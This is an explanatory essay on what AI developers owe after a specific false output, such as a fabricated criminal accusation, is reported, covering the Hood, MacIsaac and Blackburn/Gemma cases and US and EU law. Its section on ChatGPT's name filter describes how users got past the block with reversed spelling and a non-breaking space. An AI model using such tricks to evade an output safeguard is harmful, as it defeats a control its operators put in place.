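# What AI developers owe after a specific false output is reported

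## How models repeat a falsehood and how law grades fault

Large language models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the written summaries above many search results. They sometimes answer a prompt with a specific untrue statement of fact, called a false output here. Some false outputs do serious damage, as when a model attributes one person's criminal record to another. The injured person may then send a notice, which is a report that identifies the false output and says why it is untrue. The notice may go to the model's developer, which trains the model and controls its weights (the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine its answers). It may instead go to a deployer, which offers a product built on a model that another company may have trained. The law has not settled what either of them owes after a notice. Defamation law developed around newspapers and bookshops,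 and models differ from both.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had a concert booked for December 2025 with the Sipekne'katik First Nation. The organisers cancelled it after reading online that he had convictions for sexual offences, according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026). Google's AI Overview, the summary its search engine writes above the links, had merged his biography with the record of another man with the same surname. Google later amended the result. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that MacIsaac filed a claim in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million. He argues that Google is responsible for the "foreseeable republication" of the summary, as the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* puts it. As of May 2026, no later step in the case had been reported.

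Unlike a newspaper, an AI company that receives a report like his may have no article to pull up.

### A tendency with a rate

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the picking step, called sampling, is why the same question can produce different answers. As an invented example, suppose that after "In 2014 he" a model gives "won" a probability of 97% and "pleaded" 3%. About three answers in a hundred will then continue with "pleaded", which is false, and every later word will build on that error.

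Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature". At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Commercial services still don't give perfectly repeatable answers, because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine adds first and 0.1 if it subtracts first. When two words are almost equally probable, other users' traffic can therefore change which one the model picks.

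So the thing MacIsaac would be reporting is a tendency, and the natural measure of it is a recurrence rate, the share of relevant queries on which the model repeats the falsehood. If μ(q) is the share of those queries that use wording q, and p(f | q) is the probability that the answer to q contains falsehood f, then

$$r = \sum_q \mu(q)\, p(f \mid q).$$

A low rate is easy to miss and can still do harm. At r = 1%, an employee who tries twenty independent queries has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The employee would need about 300 queries to have a 95% chance of catching the falsehood at least once. Over 10,000 real queries, the same model would repeat it about a hundred times.

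A model's answer can depend on the wording of the question as well as on chance. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models carefully checked rewordings of the same questions, with sampling randomness switched off. A model switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of questions, though its average score barely changed. All 13 models dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be more consistent. Even so, a developer that tests only the complainant's phrasing learns little about whether the model will repeat the falsehood when the question is worded differently.

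Models repeat some falsehoods even when the prompt changes. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3 a multiple-choice question about treating a pregnant woman and shuffled the options. One version kept changing its answer, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Across 16 older open models, errors on a test built from popular myths mostly persisted under such changes, while errors on a medical test were much more often random.

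That difference changes what a fix would be. A developer can reproduce a persistent falsehood, change something and test again. A random one may never recur, and another false statement may take its place. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Blocking "3 July" would not have prevented the other wrong dates, so a fix would have needed to make the model answer "I don't know".

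Kalai and colleagues also show that models are most prone to errors about people whose details rarely appear in training data. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that a model's error rate after its first stage of training is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, less some small corrections. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It is likely to get Einstein's right because his appears often. Later training can reduce such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

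Developers already measure error rates. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured how often factual errors appeared on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. That average could be low even if the model often misdescribed one fiddler, because his name hardly appears in such prompts. To measure how often the falsehood about him recurs, a developer would need to run the same sort of test on questions about him.

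### Three places a false output can start

A false output can come from an association in the model's weights, even if no page ever made the false claim. An earlier version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, suggest that the model turned the subject of his work into an accusation. Models also reproduce some passages that appear often in their training text word for word, and they can copy errors from that text. Whether a falsehood was copied or came from an association, there is no database entry for an engineer to delete.

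The falsehood can also come from a retrieved document. Many products use retrieval, fetching documents at the time of the query for the model to use in its answer. If one of those documents contains a false claim, the model can repeat it faithfully.

According to the published account, the underlying facts in MacIsaac's case were true, but of two different men. Microsoft's Bing similarly merged information about Jeffery Battle, a technologist, with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The technologist sued for $25 million in July 2023. The court sent the dispute to arbitration and stayed the case. As of about September 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone reported, the docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished. Directly quoting a source can also produce a false answer from accurate text. Henderson and colleagues found a Google search result that answered a question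 about what to do during a seizure with text copied from a list of things not to do.

Each origin puts the remedy in different hands.

| Origin | Website | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association in the weights | Has nothing to fix | Can filter answers or switch models | Can change the weights or train a new version |
| False page, retrieved | Can correct or remove the page | Can stop fetching the page | Can do little, unless it also runs the search |
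| Faulty summary of true pages | Has nothing false to fix | Can suppress the summary or fetch pages that tell the two people apart | Can train the model to summarise more carefully |

Google is both developer and deployer of its AI Overviews, so it can use the fixes available to either role. A small firm that rents its model has only the deployer's fixes. Its main tool is an output filter, software outside the model that checks a response and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. The complainant usually can't tell where the falsehood came from. The company has a better chance if it kept a record of what its system fetched.

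Retrieval can also cause a falsehood to recur. Ganesh and colleagues found that adding retrieval reduced errors overall, but that rewording a question could bring up different documents and so change the answer. One answer without the falsehood therefore doesn't show that the system will no longer retrieve the page containing it.

### What makes a falsehood defamatory

Many false outputs create no legal liability. A US defamation claim needs a false and damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person or company, communicated to someone else with the required degree of fault.

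Whether an answer states a fact depends partly on the question. Henderson and colleagues imagine prompts about a man named Brian Lee. If a user asks about Lee and the answer includes a made-up robbery, that is a false factual claim. If the user asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, the user knows the answer is fiction. A request for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a robbery falls between the two. Henderson and colleagues doubt that a general warning about errors protects the company unless it actually leads the user to disbelieve the answer. A Georgia court gave such warnings more weight in 2025.

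In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than the person it defames. MacIsaac would have had no claim if he alone had seen the summary, but the organisers saw it. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) points out that publication happens each time a program answers a prompt. The rate at which a falsehood recurs is therefore also a rate of new publications.

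Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what third parties write, may also protect American defendants. Henderson and colleagues think it fits systems that quote or retrieve other people's pages better than it fits models that compose their own sentences. Where it applies, the person who posted the original falsehood is more likely to be sued than the developer. The origin of a false output may therefore affect who is liable as well as who can fix it.

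### Degrees of fault

Strict liability means responsibility for harm without proof of fault. If a new kettle has a manufacturing defect and burns its buyer, the maker pays, however careful the factory was. Libel (defamation in writing) traditionally worked in much this way at common law, and Canadian law, under which MacIsaac is suing, still starts from that rule. Strict liability for speech is very rare in the United States. Henderson and colleagues name aeronautical charts as the one exception in cases where bad information led to a death.

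Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would. A shopkeeper who leaves spilt oil on the floor all morning is negligent towards a customer who slips on it, but one who mops it up at once probably isn't.

Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and does not require spite. Someone who tells the neighbours that a café poisoned its customers after reading the inspector's report that cleared it meets the test. A developer that has been notified of a false output is in a position much like that of the defendant in *Collins v. Waters*, decided in California in 2023. She was a candidate for Congress who kept accusing her opponent of a dishonourable discharge after he had shown her an official document to the contrary. The appeal court held that her failure to check the document and her continued accusations could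 support a finding of wilful blindness, which is evidence of actual malice.

In the United States, the standard of fault depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner had won $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained some factual errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award and required public officials to prove actual malice. It reasoned that free debate always produces some errors, and that people who must guarantee every fact will stop criticising officials. Later rulings extended the rule to public figures. In *Gertz v. Welch* (1974), the Court declined to extend it to private people, because they have less access to the media to answer a falsehood and have not sought a public role that invites comment. States may set a lower standard for private plaintiffs, usually negligence, but must require some fault. If the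 statement concerns a public matter, private plaintiffs must still prove actual malice to win punitive damages or damages without proof of harm.

The point about access to the media fits chatbots poorly. A senator can rebut a newspaper story because she can read it, but a chatbot gives a falsehood to one user at a time, and she may never hear of it. The lower bar for private people seems better suited to the technology, since they are the ones who appear only once or twice in the training data. That bar covers companies too. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar firm, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI answer that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, Wolf River should need to prove only negligence. Its request to return the case to state court was still pending in about September 2025, according to Haynes Boone.

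Every developer knows that its models state falsehoods. Henderson and colleagues argue that this general knowledge may not be enough for liability, because courts applying the actual malice standard have usually required knowledge about the particular claim. A company is in a worse position if it knows that its software regularly produces one particular falsehood and does nothing. A notice can give it that knowledge. Henderson and colleagues also see a perverse incentive, because a company that studies and corrects its model's errors creates evidence of what it knew, though the same work helps to show reasonable care.

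### What a notice might require

Defamation law mainly awards damages after the harm, so a company that ignores a notice usually violates no order but risks liability for damages. Anyone drafting a rule that required specific action would have to choose among several duties, and a company could meet one of them and neglect the rest.

The company might have to investigate by checking the complaint against evidence, trying to reproduce the false output with many differently worded prompts, and finding its origin. It might have to stop the model from repeating the falsehood, or at least keep the recurrence rate below some level, using a method suited to the origin. Correcting the record would require more, because a model that stops calling MacIsaac a sex offender by refusing to discuss him still doesn't tell anyone that he isn't one.

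Informing people who were already misled is even harder. The organisers had cancelled the concert by the time Google changed anything, and giving the next user a better answer does not inform them. A newspaper can print a correction for roughly the same readers who saw the error, but an AI company answers each user separately. It can find the users it misled only if it kept logs linking answers to accounts, and keeping those logs creates a privacy problem.

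The company might also have to report back to the person who complained. A useful report would give the wordings tested, the number of queries, and how often the falsehood appeared before and after the fix. If the company only says that it fixed the problem, the complainant has to check by searching his own name, without knowing whether he has run enough searches to be sure.

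## Two company responses: a blocked name and a withdrawn model

On 21 March 2023, lawyers for Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, sent an early notice to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hood had been chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a banknote printer owned by the country's central bank, and had exposed its bribes to foreign officials. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the criminals. *Ground-breaking AI defamation case* (Kelly, 2023) reported that the false details included a guilty plea to two counts of false accounting and a 30-month prison sentence. Prosecutors never charged Hood, who was their witness.

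### What OpenAI did about Brian Hood

The letter was a "concerns notice", which Victorian law requires before anyone can sue for defamation. Crikey explained that the sender must then wait 28 days. Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI that long to fix the errors. Hood later told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that OpenAI ignored the letter at first. After several reminders, it sent what he called an aggressive reply, which relied on a small disclaimer on its website about ChatGPT's accuracy.

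During the 28 days, Crikey asked ChatGPT about Hood and could not reproduce the accusation. ChatGPT answered that nothing suggested he had been involved with Note Printing Australia or the scandal "in any way". That was also false, since he had worked there and reported the bribes. OpenAI may already have changed something, or Crikey may have received a different answer from the same model. A tester who looked only for the word "guilty" would have passed this answer despite its false denial of Hood's role.

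By Hood's account, OpenAI eventually changed the newer version of ChatGPT so that it described his role correctly, and made the older version return an error message to anyone who asked about his past. Wilding (2024), who co-directs a media research centre in Sydney, also noted that ChatGPT 4.0 no longer made the error. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from a deliberate repair, since a newer model may have got the story right without one.

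Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported on 8 February that OpenAI had quietly settled, and that Hood's lawyer confirmed the company had agreed to remove the incorrect content. Hood himself said he dropped the case because it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. These accounts could both be true if removal was all he got. Wilding adds that Hood would have struggled to prove that the falsehood had reached an audience large enough for substantial damages. The changes to ChatGPT further weakened his claim by limiting the damages he could expect, so even a slow and partial fix helped OpenAI's legal position somewhat. No court ruled on what the company owed him.

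Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, delete the text and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found that other names had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, David Faber, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza. A reader had told Techdirt about the block on Hood's name roughly a month after Hood threatened to sue, so by December 2024 it had probably been in place for a year and a half.

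According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block. Neither statement explained the other five names individually. A plausible reason for blocking Turley's name is that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that never existed. Zittrain had made no complaint and did not know why his name was blocked. The last reports of blocks on these five names date from December 2024.

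### How a name filter works

An output filter that blocks names can be a very short program. As the model writes, the filter compares the text with a list of forbidden names. When it finds a match, it erases the answer from the screen, shows an error and ends the chat. The filter checks only for the name, not the context, so "Brian Hood went to prison" and "Brian Hood exposed the bribery" trigger the same response.

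Users' experiments fit that description. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt did not contain the forbidden string, so something must have caught it in the answer. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) described a partial workaround in which one user had ChatGPT put a non-breaking space between the two words. This looks like an ordinary space to a reader, but a computer treats it as a different character, so the match failed. ChatGPT also talked freely about "David de Rothschild", although many users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild was the reason for the block. The filter matched a sequence of characters and could not identify which person they referred to.

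Filtering out a name also blocks answers that don't contain the falsehood. Suppose, as an invented example, that ChatGPT would write a certain name in 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 concern the person who complained and 50 contain the falsehood. The filter would block those 50 and the 9,950 others. The ratio gets worse if the falsehood is rarer or more people share the name. The filter can also miss the falsehood if an answer refers to "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" without naming him.

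Most of the 9,950 lost answers in that example concern people who never complained. Cuthbertson reported that a user who set his own account name to David Mayer could not get ChatGPT to repeat it. 404 Media found that a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, even in the middle of a conversation. A teacher with a Brian Hood in her class could not have asked ChatGPT to sort a pasted copy of the register. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to distinguish people who share a name. A filter could use surrounding details, such as "mayor" or "bribery", but it would then miss some differently worded versions of the accusation.

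The block suppressed the fact that Hood's reputation depended on. His lawyer told Reuters, in a story ThePrint ran as *Australian mayor readies world's 1st defamation case against OpenAI over ChatGPT content*, that Hood relied on his public record of exposing corporate misconduct. A voter who asked ChatGPT about him in December 2024 could learn nothing of that record. An error message can also raise suspicion. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on a single conspiracy forum, and a voter might reasonably wonder what a mayor had done to make a chatbot shut down at his name.

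A block still has advantages. OpenAI can add a name in minutes and test the result easily, and the block works however the user words the question. After a false accusation of a serious crime, blocking the name for a few days seems better than letting the model repeat the claim, provided that engineers use the time to find one of the narrower fixes that researchers have tested. An eighteen-month block is hard to defend on that basis. Techdirt also thought the blocks were unsustainable, but because it regards most complaints as nuisance threats and would put the responsibility on users who rely on answers without checking them. Hood's case counts against that view, because several paragraphs around the accusation gave accurate names, dates and places, which gave readers good reason to trust the rest.

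The block stopped most repetition of the accusation but did nothing to make clear that it was false. Turley said that OpenAI never contacted him. Any recovery in Hood's reputation came largely from press coverage that he sought himself.

Anyone can now ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's responses, under a formal procedure set out in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. They must supply links to the chats, precise reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs accuracy along with other factors, such as the person's role in public life and the public interest. It judges accuracy on the evidence the person sends and does not investigate disputed facts. Hood could have sent court records that named him as the whistleblower, but Turley would have had a harder time, because few documents record that something never happened. In its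 *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI promises only to consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

OpenAI could block a name because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls. Google faced a complaint about Gemma, which other people were also running. Gemma is a family of open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights Google publishes, alter them and run the result without Google's involvement.

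On 29 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, questioned a Google vice-president at a Senate hearing about false claims Gemma had generated about the activist Robby Starbuck. He replied that "hallucinations", the industry's word for false outputs, were a known issue and that Google was working hard to reduce them. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a falsehood about herself. The prompt "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" had produced the answer that, during a 1987 state senate campaign, a state trooper had alleged that she pressured him to obtain prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. No such trooper or accusation existed, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma also produced links to supposed news stories, which led to error pages or unrelated articles.

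Her letter was an unusually complete notice. She gave the prompt and the answer and explained why the answer was untrue. She asked Google to find out whether the falsehood came from the training data, later adjustment of the model or the way the system produced its answers, and to list what it would do to prevent similar falsehoods. She asked for a written reply by 6 November.

By 3 November, Google had already removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models and building on them, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google said that it had not meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use the model through an API, which lets their own software send prompts to it. On 21 November, Blackburn described Google's written reply to her in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire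 After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). By her account, Google said that hallucinations were unavoidable in all such models and treated the removal from AI Studio as sufficient.

The point about intended use has some weight, because a company that builds a reference service on a model whose maker warns against that use has taken a risk of its own. But the warning does little to protect Blackburn, whose reputation suffers equally whether a programmer or a voter reads the answer. AI Studio was also Google's own site, and Google left it open to the sort of question she asked.

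Blackburn pointed out that Gemini, Google's main commercial model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent such answers and had chosen not to in Gemma. One answer without a false accusation can't establish that, because a falsehood with a low recurrence rate is absent from most answers. Gemini may also do better just because it is a larger model. Her point about the downloaded copies was stronger, since removing Gemma from one website did not change the weights in applications that already used them.

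The withdrawal stopped AI Studio's users from using Gemma there for anything else, such as translation or summarising documents, but it did not affect anyone who had the model file. It was also temporary for the Gemma family as a whole. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the new Gemma 4 was available on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Kaggle and through Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer. Google had also put two sizes of it on AI Studio. Ollama's *gemma:7b* page still offered a first-generation model after two years. Blackburn's letter did not specify which Gemma she had used, so nobody outside Google can easily tell which of these versions still produces the story.

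### What a developer can do about copies it has released

Google could publish a corrected version by training the model not to repeat the accusation, testing it on many wordings of the question and replacing the files on its own pages. Sites that host copies would also need to replace their files, and anyone who had downloaded the old version would need to download the new one. Modified versions would be harder to correct, because a company that had trained Gemma further on its own data would have to repeat that work on the corrected weights or apply a separate fix. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement reports more than 400 million downloads since the first release and over 100,000 variants.

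Deployers often have good reasons to refuse an update. Google's original Gemma licence, from February 2024, required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Willison (2024), a software developer, objected that one of the main benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. He also found similar clauses in the licences of other open models. Google's current *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, no longer contain the requirement. Ollama's page for the first-generation model still displays the 2024 terms, so some copies may remain subject to them. In those terms, "latest version" could mean either a corrected file for the same model or a new generation that needs more powerful hardware.

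Google could also warn deployers. It can email its API customers and the companies that host Gemma, and post a notice where people download the files. It has no list of everyone who holds a copy. Its terms require anyone who passes Gemma on to include the licence, but not to tell Google who received it. But a public notice that Gemma falsely links a named senator to a sexual offence would spread the accusation to people who had never seen it. Google could instead publish the name and the subject, advise deployers to test their own versions, and give the details only to those who ask.

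Changing the licence has the least reach. Under the terms for older Gemma models, Google may restrict uses that it reasonably believes break the agreement, "remotely or otherwise", and users must delete their copies if Google terminates the agreement for a breach. A false output isn't in itself a breach, but a deployer that knowingly kept publishing a defamatory one might be breaking the law, which the terms forbid. Google could then demand deletion, but it has no way to disable a copy on someone's laptop. Google gave up most of this power for Gemma 4 by adopting Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants irrevocable rights to users who follow its conditions. New terms could apply only to future models.

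A corrected version helps deployers that are willing to switch, and a warning lets the rest add their own filter. Google could have provided both in November 2025 with modest effort, at least for the companies it could identify.

### Product law after the sale

US product law already has a rule for makers who discover a danger after the goods have left their hands. Section 10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American case law that many courts follow, makes a seller liable for harm if a reasonable seller would have given a warning after the sale. Four conditions must hold:

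- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify those who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- The warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A notice like Blackburn's would give Google the knowledge the rule requires, at least about one falsehood. Google can identify its API customers and the main hosting sites, but not someone running Gemma on an offline laptop. Those it can reach could act on a warning by filtering the answer or replacing the model. Sending one email is a trivial burden, but if thousands of people complained, deployers would receive thousands of warnings and would probably stop reading them. The rule would then favour a single regularly updated list over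 separate messages. Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless a government orders it, though a seller that volunteers to recall one must do so with reasonable care.

Section 10 is more useful to Blackburn as a model than as the basis for a legal claim. Its "harm to persons or property" includes economic loss only when that loss results from injury to a person or damage to property, so it does not cover harm to reputation. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, and not every state recognises a duty to warn after sale.

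European law has settled that software counts as a product. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and its thirteenth recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* summary notes. Liability is strict, though an injured person must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety, if it was still able to supply one. As written, this rule goes further than the American duty to warn, and it would fit the case of a developer that keeps publishing new versions of its weights.

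However, the Directive does not cover harm to reputation. According to EUbusiness, victims can claim for personal injury, damage to property and damage to data. Article 6 makes that list exhaustive, and a recital rules out claims based solely on economic loss or an invasion of privacy. A musician who lost a concert to a false AI summary would therefore have no claim under the Directive. Article 6 does count medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury, so someone who became clinically depressed because of a false accusation could try to claim. They would still have to show that the false answer made the software itself defective, and the Directive excludes information as such from its definition of a product. Someone in Hood's position would have to use defamation or data protection law, both of which the Directive leaves in place.

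## Retraction law for newspapers and other publishers

Defamation law's rules for publishers that discover their own mistakes date from the age of print. A complaint about a false newspaper story arrived days after the paper had been distributed, and American courts mostly asked what the editors had known at the time of printing. An AI company receives the complaint while its model is still generating the false statement.

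### What the publisher knew, and when

Under the usual US rule, a court judges a publisher's fault as of the time of publication. Suppose a clerk mixes up two names, and a newspaper wrongly reports on Monday that a surgeon has lost her licence. She sends proof of the error on Wednesday. If she must show actual malice, her letter can't prove it, because nobody at the paper doubted the report on Monday. An editor who refuses on Thursday to print a correction may be stubborn or careless, but the refusal is weak evidence of what anyone believed on Monday.

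In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 decision that created the actual malice standard, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the newspaper's failure to retract an advertisement when Sullivan demanded it was not adequate evidence of malice. The advertisement never named Sullivan, and the newspaper's reply to him showed a reasonable doubt that the advertisement referred to him. The reply also wasn't a final refusal, because it asked him to explain why he thought the advertisement was about him, and he chose not to answer. The Court left open whether a refusal could ever be enough. *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* (Volokh, 2021) cites a New Mexico decision that treated a refusal as evidence of the publisher's original state of mind, but adds that this theory fails whenever the original mistake was clearly innocent.

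In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own files held stories that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court asked whether the people responsible for publishing it knew it was false. At an AI company, nobody approves individual answers. A complaint may therefore prove little if it sits unread in a support queue and never reaches the engineers in charge of the output filter, who can act on it. Some plaintiffs in the American suits against AI companies have relied on their notices as evidence of fault.

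The rule protects a publisher only for what it has already sent out. If the newspaper reprints the surgeon story in its Sunday supplement, it publishes again, and a court will ask what it knew on Sunday, when it already had her proof. Leaving the envelope unopened wouldn't protect it. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes the plaintiff made available. *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, applies the same reasoning to an AI company that ignores a specific complaint and lets its program repeat the claim.

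### One publication or thousands

That argument works only if each answer counts as a new publication. It would have at common law, where each sale of a newspaper was a separate publication and gave the plaintiff a separate claim. American courts began to replace this with the single-publication rule in the mid-twentieth century. Section 577A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) treats an edition of a book or newspaper, or a broadcast, as a single publication, so the plaintiff brings one action for all the damage. Many courts also start the limitation period, which is one year in half the states and two in most of the rest, on the day the edition first appears. For a web page, that is usually the day it goes online.

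Several courts have also judged the publisher's state of mind only as of the day of publication. In *Rainbow v. WPIX*, a New York television station had mistakenly named Starlight Rainbow in an online story about another woman with the same surname. She demanded a retraction in August 2014, and the station left the story up until she sued in March 2015. A state appeal court ruled against her in 2020 because what the station learned after posting the story did not count. A federal appeal court had taken the same view in 2013, in a case brought by the basketball player Scottie Pippen over false reports that he was bankrupt. A federal court in South Carolina leaned the other way in 2007, when it refused to give a newspaper a complete defence for a news agency's story that it had kept on its website after learning of the errors.

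Volokh thinks the New York approach treats separate questions as one. A legal claim arises only once all its elements exist, including fault, so Rainbow's claim arose when the station learned of its mistake. He would still start the limitation period on the day of posting, to prevent lawsuits over forgotten stories. But as long as the publisher can edit the page, he would judge fault by what it knows now.

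A chatbot's answers don't fit the single-publication rule well. Everyone who receives an edition gets the same fixed text, but a model composes its text separately for each user, may word the accusation differently each time and often leaves it out. The Restatement's commentary describes the rule as an exception for cases where two or more people hear the same communication at the same time.

A model's release differs from the publication of a newspaper edition, because nobody receives a statement that day and the weights contain no sentence that a victim could read and complain about. A developer could still argue that the release is the edition and each answer is a copy, and this has some appeal when a model repeats a falsehood almost word for word. But in a state with a one-year limit, a person whom the model first defamed thirteen months after its release would already have lost the right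 to sue. The single-publication rule fits stored text much better. If a search engine saves one AI summary and shows it unchanged to everyone who types the same query, the summary is hard to distinguish from a web page.

A model could repeat one falsehood hundreds of times, which raises the worry about endless lawsuits. To prevent them, a court could require the plaintiff to bring a single action for the whole series and still judge fault separately for each answer. Suppose that users ask about a person 200 times a day and 5% of the answers repeat the falsehood, so ten users a day receive it. The person sends a notice on day 30, the developer reasonably needs 14 days to investigate, and it fixes the model on day 90.

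| Period | False answers | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Release to day 30 | 300 | Nothing about this falsehood |
| Day 30 to day 44 | 140 | It had a complaint to check |
| Day 44 to day 90 | 460 | It had the evidence and had had time to act |

If a court assessed fault only as of the day of release, a developer that was blameless then would escape liability for all 900 false answers. If it judged each answer separately, the last 460 would be hard to defend. A partial fix on day 44 that cut the rate to 0.5% would have left 46 of those 460, and the parties would then argue about whether a reasonable company could have done better.

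Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general rules of the common law can already govern new technology, including ChatGPT. He is probably right in principle, since a judge needs no new statute to treat a newly written answer as a new publication. But judges have disagreed for more than a decade about even the simpler case of an uncorrected web page, so neither side can predict with much confidence how a court will rule.

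### The tavern wall and the bookshop

Older law also covers people who keep someone else's libel on display. In May 1950, someone wrote on the wall of the men's toilet in a California tavern that a woman was promiscuous, gave her home telephone number and told readers to "ask for Isabelle". She sued the owners. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), the California Court of Appeal held that owners who knowingly leave such a message up after a reasonable chance to remove it republish it. Section 577(2) of the Restatement adopts the principle. Anyone who "intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove" defamatory matter that he knows is on property under his control is liable for its continued publication.

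The duty begins only when the owner knows about the libel, so a landlord need not inspect the walls. It requires only reasonable effort, and the Restatement's commentary suggests that an owner might not have to remove a libel that a vandal had carved deep into stone. Not every state accepts this duty. An Ohio appeal court rejected a similar graffiti claim in 1970 because it held that merely failing to erase a stranger's words is not publication.

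The wording of section 577(2) fits a chatbot awkwardly, because a sentence that the model has yet to write isn't on display anywhere. Its reasoning applies more easily. The Ohio objection loses its force, since a developer whose system writes the accusation again has done more than leave it alone. The exception for stone is more promising for the defence. A developer could argue that a falsehood in the model's weights is about as hard to remove as a deep carving, though an output filter may be able to block the falsehood without removing it.

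Volokh extends the duty from strangers' graffiti to a publisher's own posts. He imagines two reporters who mistake the same innocent woman for a wrongdoer. She leaves each a voicemail with proof. One hears it before posting and posts anyway, while the other hears it afterwards and leaves the story up. Both know the truth and are still harming her, so he sees no reason to hold only one liable. If the victim is a private person, he would also hold a publisher liable for negligently rejecting good evidence.

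Volokh's model statute gives an online publisher 14 days after notice to remove or correct a post. A prominent note at the top counts as a correction, so the original text can stay. The publisher has to consider only one request from each complainant about each post in any three months. Volokh regards repeated demands as the most serious drawback of his proposal, because a rich or obsessive complainant could keep sending "new" evidence. The duty could also lead publishers to remove true statements. Public Citizen's *Is there a duty to reconsider a report after its subject claims* (2018) comes from a lawyer who advises consumers when businesses they have criticised demand removal. He generally tells them not to take a post down while he assesses the case. He doubted that a duty to reconsider existed, though he conceded that Volokh is often right about such things. An AI company would be more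 tempted to give in to a demand, since it has no attachment to any particular answer and can end a complaint by filtering the name.

Volokh's duty covers only material the publisher can change. If another site copied the story, the original author owes nothing for that copy and need not even ask the site to correct it. By the same reasoning, Google would have to deal with Gemma on its own servers but not the copies other people had downloaded.

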